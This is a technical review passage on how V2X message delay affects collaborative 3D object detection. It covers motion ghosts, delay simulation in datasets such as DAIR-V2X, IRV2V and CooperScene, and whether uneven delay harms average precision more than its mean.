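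*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* gives an example with messages that are 1 s old. The detector missed some cars it had found with synchronised messages, and put other boxes well away from the true positions. *CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the leftover traces as motion ghosts. When several senders are late, one car can leave several ghosts.

Correcting for movement doesn't always remove the ghosts. In examples from Yazgan and colleagues with an irregular delay of 500 ms, an earlier method called LRCP often produced duplicate or shifted boxes where vehicles were close together. Their own method kept more boxes near the visible vehicles but still produced false detections.

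In late fusion, the effect of a late message depends on how the ego vehicle recognises duplicate boxes. Suppose it treats two boxes as the same object when their IoU is above 0.3. A car moving at 10 m/s then gets a second box once the message is more than 242 ms old, and a car at 25 m/s gets one after 97 ms. With fresher messages, non-maximum suppression keeps only the more confident box. If the collaborator is closer to the car, this may well be the collaborator's old box, and the ego vehicle loses a correct detection.

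The framework in *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) avoids this loss by always removing the roadside unit's copy when two boxes describe the same object. However, it keeps any box that doesn't overlap another, so without a correction for movement, a car at 25 m/s would appear twice once the message was 180 ms old.

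### When a late message is worse than none

If the ego vehicle already has a clear view of an object, a late message adds little and can make the result worse. Suppose the blue car correctly detects four cars by itself, which gives an AP of 1. A late message then adds a duplicate of each car, ranked just below the correct box. The correct boxes are now at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7, with precisions of 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, and AP falls to 0.71. If all the duplicates had ranked below the four correct boxes, AP would still be 1. Sun and colleagues limit this loss by ranking the ego vehicle's confident detections above everything from the roadside unit.

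Delay and pose error together can make a collaborative system detect objects less accurately than the ego vehicle does alone. Li and colleagues tested TraF-Align, a method that corrects for movement, on real recordings with a delay of 100 ms. It obtained an AP@0.5 of 78.8, compared with 62.2 for the ego vehicle alone. Adding a step that corrects poses by matching boxes reduced the score to 73.2, even though the poses had no added noise. With pose noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°, the combination scored 60.7, slightly worse than using no messages. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate boxes and false matches, a few of which can pull the estimated pose far from the true one.

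Late messages can't spoil the ego vehicle's own detection of a hidden object, because it has none. Zhang and colleagues staged a scene at a test site in which the ego vehicle was about to turn right at a red light while obstacles hid a car approaching from the left. The car was hidden for 25 frames. AutoCast found it in 20 of them, using late points with no correction for movement. RAO found it in all 25 and placed its boxes closer to the true position than AutoCast did. EMP found it in only 13, because it chooses which points to share by distance and sometimes left out those on the hidden car. Missing points therefore did more harm than late ones in this scene, though it was a single test lasting 2.5 s.

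This benefit barely shows in strict scores. If a late message reveals a hidden car but places it 1 m too far back, the box is a false positive under AP@0.7 and the car still counts as missed, although the same box is correct under AP@0.5. The message can therefore lower the AP@0.7 score even though it warns the ego vehicle of a real danger. Pose error has the same effect on the scores. On V2X-Seq, Sun and colleagues found that the V2X-ViT network raised AP@0.5 from 70.9 to 77.8 but AP@0.7 only from 62.2 to 63.0. They conclude that such networks find the hidden vehicles but cannot place them precisely enough.

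The displacement can still be dangerous, because it makes an approaching car seem further away. Suppose a hidden car is 30 m from a junction and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 2 s. A message 300 ms old places it 34.5 m away, so it seems to be 2.3 s from the junction. If the car's speed is constant, the ego vehicle overestimates the time until the car arrives by exactly the age of the message. If the car came into the collaborator's view after the sensor data was captured, the message does not include it.

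## How benchmarks simulate delay and what they leave out

Researchers usually test a detector under delay by taking a synchronised recording and replacing each collaborator's matching frame with an older one. They keep the ground-truth boxes at the ego vehicle's time and compute average precision (AP) as usual. The test needs no radio, so the result depends on which older frame the researcher chooses and how much motion the recording contains.

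### DAIR-V2X

*DAIR-V2X* (2022) reports an early test of this kind on real traffic. Yu, Luo and colleagues drove a car with a 40-beam lidar through 28 Beijing intersections equipped with 300-beam lidars, and selected 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. Every scene has one vehicle and one roadside unit. Both lidars sweep ten times a second, and the time offset between their captures varies.

Two sweeps count as synchronous if they are at most 10 ms apart. Yu and colleagues relaxed this limit to 30 ms to get more annotated pairs, and ended up with about 9,300. Where only the roadside unit had a box for an object, they added that box to the vehicle's annotations. A car at 15 m/s moves 0.45 m in 30 ms, so its added ground-truth box could be that far out of place unless the annotators corrected it by hand. This error matters little at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which allows the box of a 4.5 m car to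 be off by 1.5 m, but it is more than half of the 0.79 m allowed at 0.7.

The delayed versions of the dataset, called VIC-Async-k, replace each roadside sweep with the one k sweeps earlier, so the roadside information is about 100 ms old at k = 1 and 200 ms old at k = 2. The table gives the 3D AP@0.5 of PointPillars detectors for objects up to 100 m ahead of the vehicle and 39 m to either side.

| Method | Synchronous | One frame late | Two frames late |
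|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 31.33 | – | – |
| Late fusion | 41.90 | 40.21 | 35.29 |
| Late fusion with time compensation | – | 40.79 | 36.72 |
| Early fusion | 50.03 | 47.47 | – |

Late fusion lost 1.7 points with one frame of delay, and early fusion lost 2.6. With two frames of delay, late fusion lost 6.6 points but still scored 4 points more than the vehicle alone.

Movement may not explain the whole drop at two frames of delay. The late-fusion messages averaged 341 bytes in the one-frame test and 307 bytes in the two-frame test, so the roadside unit contributed about 10% fewer boxes. Shifting a recording by another 100 ms shouldn't change the number of boxes, which suggests that some roadside detections were missing from the two-frame test.

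### Time Compensation Late Fusion

The time compensation in the table is a method that Yu and colleagues call Time Compensation Late Fusion. It moves the roadside boxes forward in time before merging them with the vehicle's own:

1. The roadside detector processes two successive sweeps, and the system pairs the boxes that belong to the same object.
2. For each pair, it divides the displacement by the time between the sweeps to get a velocity. If a box has no partner, a small neural network estimates its velocity from its position and the motion in the rest of the scene.
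3. It moves each box in a straight line, at its estimated velocity, to where the object should be when the vehicle's sweep takes place.
4. It matches the moved boxes to the vehicle's boxes by distance, using the Hungarian method, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total cost. It then merges the two lists.

Suppose the roadside unit places a car at 50.0 m along the road and, 100 ms later, at 51.2 m. The car's velocity is 12 m/s. If the vehicle's sweep comes 200 ms after the second roadside sweep, the method puts the car at 51.2 + 12 × 0.2 = 53.6 m. Without compensation, the box would be 2.4 m too far back.

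The method recovered 0.6 of the 1.7 points lost to a one-frame delay and 1.4 of the 6.6 points lost to a two-frame delay. Yu and colleagues stress that compensation helps more when the delay is longer. It did recover more points at two frames, but the share of the loss it recovered fell from about a third to about a fifth.

Errors in the boxes may be one reason the gain is so small. Suppose the detector places the car 0.2 m too far back in the first sweep and 0.2 m too far forward in the second. The apparent velocity rises from 12 to 16 m/s, and the moved box ends up 1 m too far forward. For a moving car, this is still better than the error of more than 2 m without compensation. But the same two errors make a parked car appear to move at 4 m/s, so compensation increases its position error from 0.2 m to 1 m.

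### Irregular delay in IRV2V

Every message in VIC-Async-k is late by the same number of frames. Wei and colleagues created the simulated dataset IRV2V (Irregular V2V) to test CoBEVFlow, their method for moving features along estimated motion, under uneven delays. Each scene has two to five connected vehicles with 32-beam lidars that nominally sweep every 100 ms. Two uniformly distributed random terms disturb this timing. Each vehicle other than the ego vehicle has a constant shift of up to 50 ms in either direction, which represents unsynchronised clocks. Each of its captures also has an error of up to 10 ms, which represents noise in the sensor trigger.

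The ego vehicle has the capture time of each message, so the constant shift acts as a capture offset, not a clock error. Two collaborators' capture times can differ by up to 120 ms. At the dataset's average speed for moving vehicles, 25.6 km/h, a 50 ms shift displaces a car by only 0.36 m.

To produce longer delays, Wei and colleagues use a second step, in which they draw the number of frames between received messages from a binomial distribution. This distribution counts the successes in n independent trials, each with success probability p, so the mean is n·p frames and the standard deviation is √(n·p·(1 − p)). They label each test by its mean, from 0 to 500 ms. The mean applies to both the age of the newest message and the gap between successive messages, so in a 300 ms test the ego vehicle has older information and fewer positions from which to estimate motion.

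Delay distributions with the same mean can have different spreads. With a mean of three frames, the standard deviation is 0.87 frames for n = 4 and p = 0.75, but 1.64 frames for n = 30 and p = 0.1. If n stays at 10, raising the mean from 100 ms to 500 ms also raises the standard deviation from 0.95 to 1.58 frames, so a drop in score between those two tests would reflect both a longer average delay and a wider spread. Independent draws also rarely produce long runs of late messages, which a congested channel can easily cause.

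Wei and colleagues applied the same sampling to DAIR-V2X and found a much smaller effect. When the mean interval rose from 0 to 100 ms, the AP@0.7 of ordinary late fusion fell from 75.1 to 38.5 on IRV2V but only from 53.8 to 47.9 on DAIR-V2X. One likely reason is that 77% of the vehicles in IRV2V are moving faster than 1 km/h. IRV2V also has more collaborators, each of which can add displaced boxes. Late fusion also had less accuracy to lose on DAIR-V2X, where even without delay it scored lower than the vehicle alone, which reached 58.7.

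### Which datasets include delay

Few datasets contain measured message delays, but researchers can add delay afterwards by replacing current frames with earlier ones. The table draws on the survey by Yazgan, Akkanapragada and Zöllner (2024), *Collaborative Perception Datasets in Autonomous Driving*, and on later papers for the newer datasets. "Simulated" in the last column means the dataset's creators added delay themselves, in the data or in their tests.

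| Dataset | Agents | Data | Message delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | 2–7 vehicles | Simulated | Absent |
| V2XSet | 2–7 vehicles and roadside units | Simulated | Simulated |
| V2X-Sim 2.0 | 2–5 vehicles and a roadside unit | Simulated | Absent |
| IRV2V | 2–5 vehicles | Simulated | Simulated, irregular |
| DAIR-V2X | 1 vehicle, 1 roadside unit | Real | Simulated, fixed |
| V2V4Real | 2 vehicles | Real | Simulated, fixed |
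| LUCOOP | 3 vehicles | Real | Absent |
| V2X-Real | Several vehicles and roadside units | Real | Absent |
| UrbanIng-V2X | 2 vehicles, roadside sensors at 3 intersections | Real | Absent |
| CooperScene | 3 vehicles, 1 roadside unit | Real | Recorded |

Datasets with more agents do not necessarily provide better evidence about delay. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) provides data from two vehicle lidars and 12 roadside lidars in Ingolstadt, Germany, but no radio measurements. LUCOOP has three real vehicles but was published without detection results.

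For CooperScene, Wu and colleagues recorded latency, throughput, packet loss and jitter (short-term variation in latency) alongside the sensor data. Each vehicle and the roadside unit sent test traffic to the others at 5 Mbit/s, and the receivers logged the results every 100 ms. Wu and colleagues report that no earlier real-world dataset recorded the throughput of C-V2X radios. V2X-ReaLO, an online test framework that Yang and colleagues cite, measures message size and latency over Wi-Fi.

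### Delay in whole frames

Simulating delay by replacing the current frame with an earlier one only allows delays in steps of one sweep, which is 100 ms in most datasets and 200 ms in V2X-Sim. But for a 4.5 m car moving at 25 m/s, a box that is 32 ms old already falls below the 0.7 IoU threshold. For fast cars, the most important part of the decline in detection accuracy therefore happens between zero delay and the shortest delay that can be simulated this way.

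Yang and colleagues measured the decline frame by frame on two CooperScene scenes, delaying all messages of the CoSDH network by the same amount. These are bird's-eye-view scores:

| Delay in frames | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.17 | 47.51 |
| 1 | 62.67 | 42.24 |
| 2 | 57.21 | 37.60 |
| 3 | 52.90 | 35.99 |
| 5 | 48.59 | 34.65 |
| 8 | 46.34 | 33.13 |

At the 0.5 threshold, the first frame of delay lowers AP by 1.5 points and the second by another 5.5. Late fusion on DAIR-V2X followed nearly the same pattern, with losses of 1.7 and 4.9. The displacement limits may explain this pattern. After 100 ms, a 4.5 m car fails the 0.5 threshold only if it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, but after 200 ms it fails at 7.5 m/s, a common speed in town. At the 0.7 threshold these limits are about 8 and 4 m/s, and the first frame causes the largest loss, 5.3 points. A benchmark that reports only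 AP@0.5 at 100 ms could easily make such a delay seem harmless.

The direction of rounding also matters. Yang and colleagues round down, so a message that takes 893 ms counts as eight frames late and one that takes 99 ms counts as on time. This assumes the ego vehicle can wait almost a full sweep for a message before fusing. If it fuses as soon as its own sweep ends, the same two messages are nine frames and one frame late. The extra frame hardly changes the score for the slower message, but it could move the faster one from the first row of the table to the second.

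### Missing senders

DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real provide the ego vehicle with only one collaborator. The age of its messages can vary over time, but these datasets cannot show what happens when the ego vehicle fuses a fresh map from one collaborator with an old map from another, or how senders delay one another by competing for the channel.

In CooperScene, this competition reversed the benefit of adding collaborators. Wu and colleagues found that, with an unlimited network, V2VNet's AP@0.7 rose from 0.23 with the roadside unit as the only collaborator to 0.50 with all three. Over the C-V2X link, adding the other two collaborators lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.13. With the roadside unit alone, the link appeared to lower the score by only 0.03.

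Even with several collaborators in the dataset, an experiment may not test differing delays. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues delayed every full message by eight frames. They estimate that messages in their replay would take about 110 ms with one collaborator, 350 ms with two and 720 ms with three, and they acknowledge that eight frames is pessimistic for fewer than three collaborators. The experiment therefore bases the length of its delays on a real link but leaves out how they vary.

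Dense simulated traffic may be another reason bad messages look harmless in benchmarks. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, added strong random noise to one collaborator's features in V2X-Sim, and AP@0.5 fell only from 94.8 to 94.1. Removing the roadside unit lowered it by only 0.1. They attribute these small drops to the simulator placing connected vehicles so densely that several cover the same objects, but they did not test that explanation directly, nor did they test delay. If they are right, a single very late sender could do little damage in V2X-Sim and far more on a real road with few connected vehicles.

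The number of collaborators can also vary greatly within one dataset. In the validation split of V2X-Real, Zhao and colleagues found no collaborator within 70 m in 27% of frames. In the part of the test split they examined, only 7 of 1,253 frames had no collaborator within communication range and 895 had two or more, though they did not state the range used for this count. Delay can't affect a frame where the ego vehicle receives no messages, so the same delay would probably appear less harmful on the validation split.

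### Delay that ignores distance and message size

On a real link, a distant collaborator usually has a weaker signal, so its messages take longer to transmit. Neither VIC-Async-k nor binomial sampling includes this effect, though one published test does make delay proportional to distance. This could matter because collaborators are especially useful for distant objects. In V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues found that the roadside unit added 0.1 points overall but 1.2 points for objects more than 30 m from the ego vehicle. If the messages that cover those objects are also the oldest, a test with delays unrelated to distance will understate the harm from delay.

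The effect of message size on delay is an even larger omission. Yu and colleagues report average bytes per message as a separate score and note that smaller messages mean less delay. But in VIC-Async-1, early and late fusion are both exactly one frame late, even though early-fusion messages are about 4,000 times larger. At 1.6 Mbit/s, the rate that CooperScene's CoSDH times imply, a 341-byte late-fusion message would take 1.7 ms, while a 1.36-million-byte early-fusion message would take 6.8 s, or 68 frames. Early fusion's 7-point lead at one frame of delay therefore doesn't show how the two methods would compare over the same link.

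The same caution applies to comparisons between methods in which vehicles share features. If one method sends a tenth as much data as another, testing both at a mean delay of 300 ms removes its main advantage. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing delay from message size, but they leave out processing time and the competition between full messages and small updates for the channel. They also assume vehicles know each other's current poses without delay, so their scores exclude most of the pose errors that late messages can cause.

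### Parked cars and average precision

AP usually pools all objects in a scene, including stationary objects, whose positions delay does not affect. In the CooperScene test data that Yang and colleagues used, 72% of the true boxes belong to objects moving at less than 2 m/s. Suppose a detector finds 70% of these slow objects and 60% of the faster ones, for an overall recall of 67%. If delay halves its recall for the faster objects, overall recall drops only to 59%.

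Yang and colleagues scored moving objects separately on 128 frames from CooperScene's training scenes, counting an object as moving if it travelled at least half a metre in half a second. With messages eight frames late, 3D AP@0.7 was 31.0 overall but only 7.7 for moving objects. They then added small, on-time updates for the parts of the feature map that had changed most. The overall score rose by about a third, to 40.8, and the score for moving objects nearly tripled, to 20.7. The score for objects that the ego vehicle could barely detect by itself also rose, from 18.1 to 30.1.

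These numbers compare two ways of sharing features over a slow link, so they don't give the loss from delay at each speed. Splitting AP by speed is also a problem because a false box has no true speed, so Yang and colleagues count every false box in every speed group. When they compared two update schemes on the test data, AP@0.5 rose by 8 to 11 points for moving objects and by 2 points for nearly stationary ones. The boxes around the nearly stationary objects had not become more accurate, so their score probably rose because there were fewer false boxes elsewhere in the scene.

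Counting errors directly avoids some of this. Yang and colleagues define a ghost as a false box within 2 m of a place that a vehicle occupied during the previous 1.7 s, if the vehicle is now at least 3 m from that place. On the test data, a delay of eight frames increased ghosts from 467 to 9,899. Total false boxes rose by 9,931, so ghosts account for about 95% of the increase. A fall in AP would not show this, because it could equally come from missed objects or inaccurate boxes.

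AP also becomes insensitive to long delays. As the delay grows from three to eight frames, AP@0.7 in the frame-by-frame table falls by only 2.9 points, while the position error of a car at 10 m/s grows from 3 m to 8 m. Once the old box has fallen below the IoU threshold, moving it further away has little effect on the score. The larger position error could still matter a great deal to a driver waiting to pull out, because the error in the car's apparent arrival time grows as the message ages.

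Overall AP can also fall by less than the AP in every distance band, because it is not an average of the bands. At one frame of delay on DAIR-V2X, late fusion lost between 3.3 and 3.5 points in each of three bands (0–30 m, 30–50 m and 50–100 m), but only 1.7 points overall.

Pooling different kinds of road user also hides differences in how delay affects them. *Select2Drive* (2025) merges the results for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians into one score in its tests with added latency, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A pedestrian moves much more slowly than a car but has a much shorter box, so a delay could affect either one more, and the merged score does not show which. Researchers cannot yet use CooperScene to compare them, because its first release labels only cars.

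Scores are hard to compare across papers, even when the papers use the same recordings. On DAIR-V2X, the AP@0.5 for the vehicle alone is 31.3 in the original paper, 67.4 in tests by Wei and colleagues and 68.5 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Wei and colleagues used annotations that cover all directions around the vehicle, while Zhao and colleagues scored only cars and divided the scenes differently. Scores also vary randomly between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained the same network twice on V2X-Real and got scores of 40.3 and 39.0, so a one-point gap under delay between two separately trained networks is weak evidence that one handles delay better.

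### Braking and collisions

AP does not measure whether a car brakes in time. That requires closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle drives using its detections and its driving changes what happens next. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes online tests of complete systems on 32 routes, both with normal communication and with added latency and pose errors. The tests exposed weaknesses in key components. *Select2Drive* also includes driving tests, in which a planner trained by imitation relies on the shared perception.

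*CoPEM* (2022) simulates latency without running a detector. A model of typical perception errors converts the true state of the simulated world into what the vehicle would perceive, and the driving software Apollo acts on the result. To add a latency of l, the model uses the true state at time t − l instead of the state at time t, so the vehicle reacts exactly l later. At 15 m/s with a latency of 300 ms, the vehicle travels an extra 4.5 m before it begins to brake.

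This method gives everything the vehicle perceives the same age, and *CoPEM* explicitly leaves out delays that differ between senders. The method therefore cannot reproduce cases where a late message conflicts with the vehicle's own fresh detections and might make it brake for an object that isn't there.

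## Whether uneven delay does more harm than its average

Suppose three collaborators detect the same car, which is travelling at 10 m/s, and their messages are 50, 150 and 400 ms old. The average age is 200 ms. As Wei and colleagues point out, messages of different ages record one moving object in several positions. Here the car appears 0.5, 1.5 and 4 m behind its true position. If all three messages were 200 ms old, they would agree on a single position 2 m back. The average position error is 2 m in both cases, but the boxes differ:

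| Message age | Distance behind the true position | IoU for a 4.5 m car |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.5 m | 0.80 |
| 150 ms | 1.5 m | 0.50 |
| 400 ms | 4.0 m | 0.06 |
| 200 ms | 2.0 m | 0.38 |

When the messages are equally old, the ego vehicle gets one box, which counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7. When their ages differ, the freshest box passes all three thresholds and the oldest fails them all. With a duplicate threshold of 0.3, the ego vehicle merges the two fresher boxes, whose IoU is 0.64, but the oldest remains as a ghost box.

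Whether uneven delay is worse than a steady 200 ms delay depends largely on which sender can see the car. Uneven delay is better if only the sender whose message is 50 ms old can see it, and worse if only the sender whose message is 400 ms old can.

When delays are uneven, the ego vehicle can also choose to ignore the oldest messages. *Select2Col* (2023) reports tests in which adding one collaborator with a set latency could improve detection if the latency was small, but made detection worse if it was large. In the example, ignoring the oldest message would reduce the average age from 200 to 100 ms, but the ego vehicle would lose any object that only that message's sender can see. If all three messages were the same age, ignoring one would not reduce the average.

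### A controlled test on OPV2V

Wu, Peng and Yu tested the effect of unevenness directly in *Fresh2comm*. They ran an already trained Where2comm network, in which vehicles share only selected parts of their feature maps, on OPV2V with three kinds of delay. In the first test, all vehicles' data, including the ego vehicle's own, was late by the same amount, as it would be with slow computation. In the second, only the collaborators' data was late, again by a constant amount. In the third, each collaborator's delay was proportional to its distance from the ego vehicle.

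| Delay | AP@0.3 | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.805 |
| All vehicles, 0.1 s | 0.855 | 0.709 | 0.148 |
| All vehicles, 0.2 s | 0.618 | 0.183 | 0.036 |
| All vehicles, 0.3 s | 0.258 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| All vehicles, 0.4 s | 0.124 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| All vehicles, 0.5 s | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| All vehicles, 1 s | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Collaborators only, 0.1 s | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.435 |
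| Collaborators only, 0.2 s | 0.750 | 0.481 | 0.227 |
| Collaborators only, 0.3 s | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.196 |
| Proportional to distance, coefficient 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.836 | 0.735 |
| Proportional to distance, coefficient 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.253 |
| Proportional to distance, coefficient 1 | 0.395 | 0.314 | 0.211 |

Delay on all vehicles does the most damage because it leaves the ego vehicle with no fresh data. With a delay of 1 s, even AP@0.3 is close to zero. Delay shouldn't affect the detection of parked cars, so either almost everything in these scenes moves or the ego vehicle's own movement also displaced the boxes.

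Wu, Peng and Yu conclude from the other two tests that uneven delay causes a loss of critical information. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A constant delay of 0.2 s and a distance coefficient of 1 give similar AP@0.7, at 0.227 and 0.211, so the boxes are about equally inaccurate.
2. AP@0.3, which mainly reflects whether the detector found the objects, is 0.750 with the constant delay but only 0.395 with the distance-dependent one.
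3. The second condition differs in having uneven delays, so the unevenness must have made the detector lose objects.

The last step is valid only if the two conditions have about the same average delay, and similar AP@0.7 scores are poor evidence that they do. Between constant delays of 0.2 and 0.3 s, AP@0.7 falls by 0.031, while AP@0.3 falls by 0.25. By linear interpolation between those two rows, an AP@0.7 of 0.211 corresponds to a constant delay of about 0.25 s, at which AP@0.3 would be about 0.62. This adjustment alone removes more than a third of the gap.

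The average delay in the distance test is unknown, because the printed unit of the coefficient relating delay to distance cannot be right. Wu, Peng and Yu give the coefficient in seconds per metre. At 0.1 s/m, a message from a collaborator 50 m away would arrive 5 s late, yet AP@0.7 with that coefficient is 0.735, far above the 0.435 for a constant delay of 0.1 s. The true delays must have been much shorter than the printed unit implies.

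Whatever the coefficient's unit, doubling it should double the average delay. The row for 0.5 matches the constant 0.2 s delay nearly as well as the row for 1, since its AP@0.7 is 0.253. Using the row for 0.5 instead shrinks the gap in AP@0.3 from 0.355 to 0.107. If 0.5 is closer to the right match, most of the original gap came from comparing a 0.2 s delay with one about twice as long.

Distance is also a confounding factor, because the most distant collaborators had the oldest messages and are often the only ones that can see objects far from the ego vehicle. Assigning the same set of delays to collaborators at random would separate the effect of unevenness from the effect of delaying the most useful messages. A low AP@0.3 does not prove that objects were missed, because ghosts lower it too. Wu, Peng and Yu tested only one detector, which cannot correct for movement.

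Scores also decline more evenly in the distance test. Averaging over a range of delays smooths any sharp drop, so a perfectly predictable effect would produce this more even decline. The paper instead takes it as a sign that uneven delay causes unpredictable losses.

### Why spread can lower one score and raise another

Variation in delay can change the average score even when messages are consistent with one another. If all collaborators share the same delay, but it alternates between 0 and 200 ms from frame to frame, the overall score should be roughly the average of the scores for constant delays of 0 and 200 ms. The mixed rows below are estimates calculated this way from the collaborators-only scores above, not measurements by Wu, Peng and Yu.

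| Delay | AP@0.3 | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100 ms (measured) | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.435 |
| Half 0 ms, half 200 ms (calculated) | 0.807 | 0.670 | 0.516 |
| Constant 200 ms (measured) | 0.750 | 0.481 | 0.227 |
| Half 100 ms, half 300 ms (calculated) | 0.680 | 0.571 | 0.316 |

When delays average 100 ms, making them uneven lowers AP@0.3 by about 0.05 and raises AP@0.7 by about 0.08. It lowers AP@0.5 by 0.14 at that average but raises it by 0.09 when delays average 200 ms.

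Whether uneven delay does more harm than its average depends on how old a message can be before its box fails the overlap threshold. For a car moving at 10 m/s, that limit is 242 ms at a threshold of 0.3 and 79 ms at 0.7. If every message is 200 ms old, the box passes at 0.3, and spreading the ages around that average can only push some messages over the limit. At 0.7 the box already fails, so the same spread can only bring some messages back under the limit. Real traffic contains many speeds, so the score declines gradually with age, first at an increasing rate and then at a decreasing one. Spread lowers the average score where the decline is speeding up and raises it where the decline is slowing down.

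If f(x) is the score at a constant delay x, and delays have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score is approximately

f(μ) + ½ · f″(μ) · σ²

where f″ is the second derivative, which is negative where the decline is getting steeper and positive where it is levelling off. The effect grows with the square of the spread, so doubling σ roughly quadruples it. If the curve is straight, spread makes no difference.

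This calculation is approximate because AP ranks the boxes from all frames together instead of averaging over frames. Suppose half the frames would score 1 alone and the other half 0. The combined AP is 0.5, the same as the average, if every false box ranks below every correct one, but only about 0.25 if correct and false boxes alternate down the ranking. The combined AP can also exceed the average, for instance when confident boxes from fresh frames move ahead of false boxes from late ones.

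Other constant-delay tests allow the same calculation. *EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores at delays from 0 to 400 ms for V2V4Real and DAIR-V2X-Seq, two sets of real recordings with one collaborator each. Its Where2comm scores come from the earlier TraF-Align paper. The last row uses the frame-by-frame CooperScene scores that Yang and colleagues measured. Each number is the calculated change in AP points when half the messages are one frame newer than the average and half are one frame older.

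| Detector and dataset | AP@0.5 around 100 ms | AP@0.5 around 200 ms | AP@0.7 around 100 ms | AP@0.7 around 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2comm, OPV2V | −14.0 | +9.0 | +8.1 | +8.9 |
| Where2comm, V2V4Real | +0.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Where2comm, DAIR-V2X-Seq | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| CoSDH, CooperScene | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

Spread in the delays raises AP@0.7 in every case. On V2V4Real it also raises AP@0.5 slightly, because that score declines most in the first 100 ms and then levels off. The effects are much smaller on V2V4Real's real recordings than on OPV2V, mostly because delay lowers Where2comm's accuracy far less there. A 300 ms delay reduces its AP@0.5 from 67.0 to 56.2 on V2V4Real and from 85.9 to 33.2 on OPV2V.

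Curvature explains only part of the distance test's results. Compared with a constant delay of 0.2 s, a distance coefficient of 0.5 lowers AP@0.3 and raises AP@0.7, as the calculation predicts for a similar average delay. But it also lowers AP@0.5, which the calculation predicts would rise. A longer average delay could explain this drop, as could conflicts between messages of different ages, which the calculation leaves out.

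Wu, Peng and Yu saw a similar trade-off when they used transmit power to even out the delays among five vehicles, with AP@0.3 rising and AP@0.7 falling. They acknowledge that accuracy at the stricter threshold can be better when delay is highly variable.

### Fixed and irregular delay with the same mean

Yazgan and colleagues compared fixed and irregular delay at the same average on DAIR-V2X. They tested LRCP, a fusion network that corrects for estimated movement, and their own method, which makes limited corrections to late features. In the irregular tests, they drew the delays from a binomial distribution. These are AP@0.7 scores:

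| Average delay | LRCP, fixed | LRCP, irregular | Yazgan and colleagues, fixed | Yazgan and colleagues, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.669 | – | 0.664 | – |
| 100 ms | 0.664 | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 300 ms | 0.652 | 0.639 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 500 ms | 0.603 | 0.611 | 0.635 | 0.635 |

Making the delay irregular lowered LRCP's score by 0.013 at an average delay of 300 ms but raised it by 0.008 at 500 ms, and it made no difference to the other method. The average delay mattered far more. Increasing it from 100 to 500 ms lowered LRCP's score by 0.061 with fixed delay and 0.052 with irregular delay.

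The pattern was the same when Yazgan and colleagues also removed blocks of the collaborator's features to imitate packet loss. Irregular delay then lowered LRCP's score from 0.628 to 0.622 at 300 ms and raised it from 0.598 to 0.604 at 500 ms. Their own method's scores under the two kinds of delay never differed by more than 0.002.

At an average delay of 300 ms, the loss from uneven delay is predicted quite well by the curvature of the score as delay increases. Yazgan and colleagues use a binomial probability of 0.3 at this average, which implies ten trials and a standard deviation of about 145 ms. LRCP's score declines slowly up to 300 ms and much faster after that, so the older messages lower the score more than the fresher ones raise it. Weighting LRCP's fixed-delay scores by the binomial probabilities predicts a score of 0.642, close to the measured 0.639. This calculation interpolates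 linearly between the tested delays and assumes that the decline continues beyond 500 ms. For the method of Yazgan and colleagues, whose score declines more evenly, it predicts a gain of about 0.003, but the measured score did not change.

There is no equivalent check at 500 ms, where about 38% of the draws would exceed the longest fixed delay tested. The gain at 500 ms would make sense if LRCP's score levels off at longer delays.

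Differences this small could have other causes. Yazgan and colleagues report one score per condition, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with another random draw of delays. The irregular tests also vary the gaps between earlier messages, which both methods use to estimate what has changed. LRCP's loss at 300 ms could therefore come partly from those uneven gaps, not only from the age of the newest message.

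DAIR-V2X has only one collaborator, so it also cannot be used to test the disagreement between senders in the opening example. A late message in this dataset can conflict only with the ego vehicle's own fresh data, and that conflict also occurs when the delay is fixed.

### Tests with several senders

The IRV2V dataset has several collaborators. Wei and colleagues report that adding a 200 ms disturbance to a 300 ms latency reduced the AP@0.5 of CoBEVFlow by only 0.25%. The baseline is apparently an undisturbed 300 ms delay, since their results show a fall from 0.864 with no delay to 0.831 with an irregular delay averaging 300 ms. They mention the 0.25% only in their introduction. They do not describe the distribution of the disturbance, and their tables contain no fixed-delay scores to check that figure against.

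Uneven delay plausibly adds only a small error when a method moves each sender's features according to their age. If an object keeps a steady speed and the method estimates that speed correctly, its features end up in the same place whatever the message's age. If the object accelerates or brakes at a constant rate a, a straight-line correction from its speed at capture is wrong by ½ · a · Δt², where Δt is the message's age. The average error is therefore proportional to the average squared age, μ² + σ², where μ is the mean age and σ is the standard deviation. It is 54% larger for messages aged 50, 150 and 400 ms than for three messages aged 200 ms, although the mean age is the same.

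The extra error is usually too small to matter. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the correction for the 400 ms old message is wrong by 0.24 m, well within the 0.79 m allowed for a 4.5 m car at the 0.7 threshold. In near-emergency braking at 8 m/s², the error is 0.64 m, which leaves little room for other errors. Position errors caused by a wrong speed estimate grow only in proportion to message age, so spread in delay does not increase their average size, though it concentrates them in the oldest messages.

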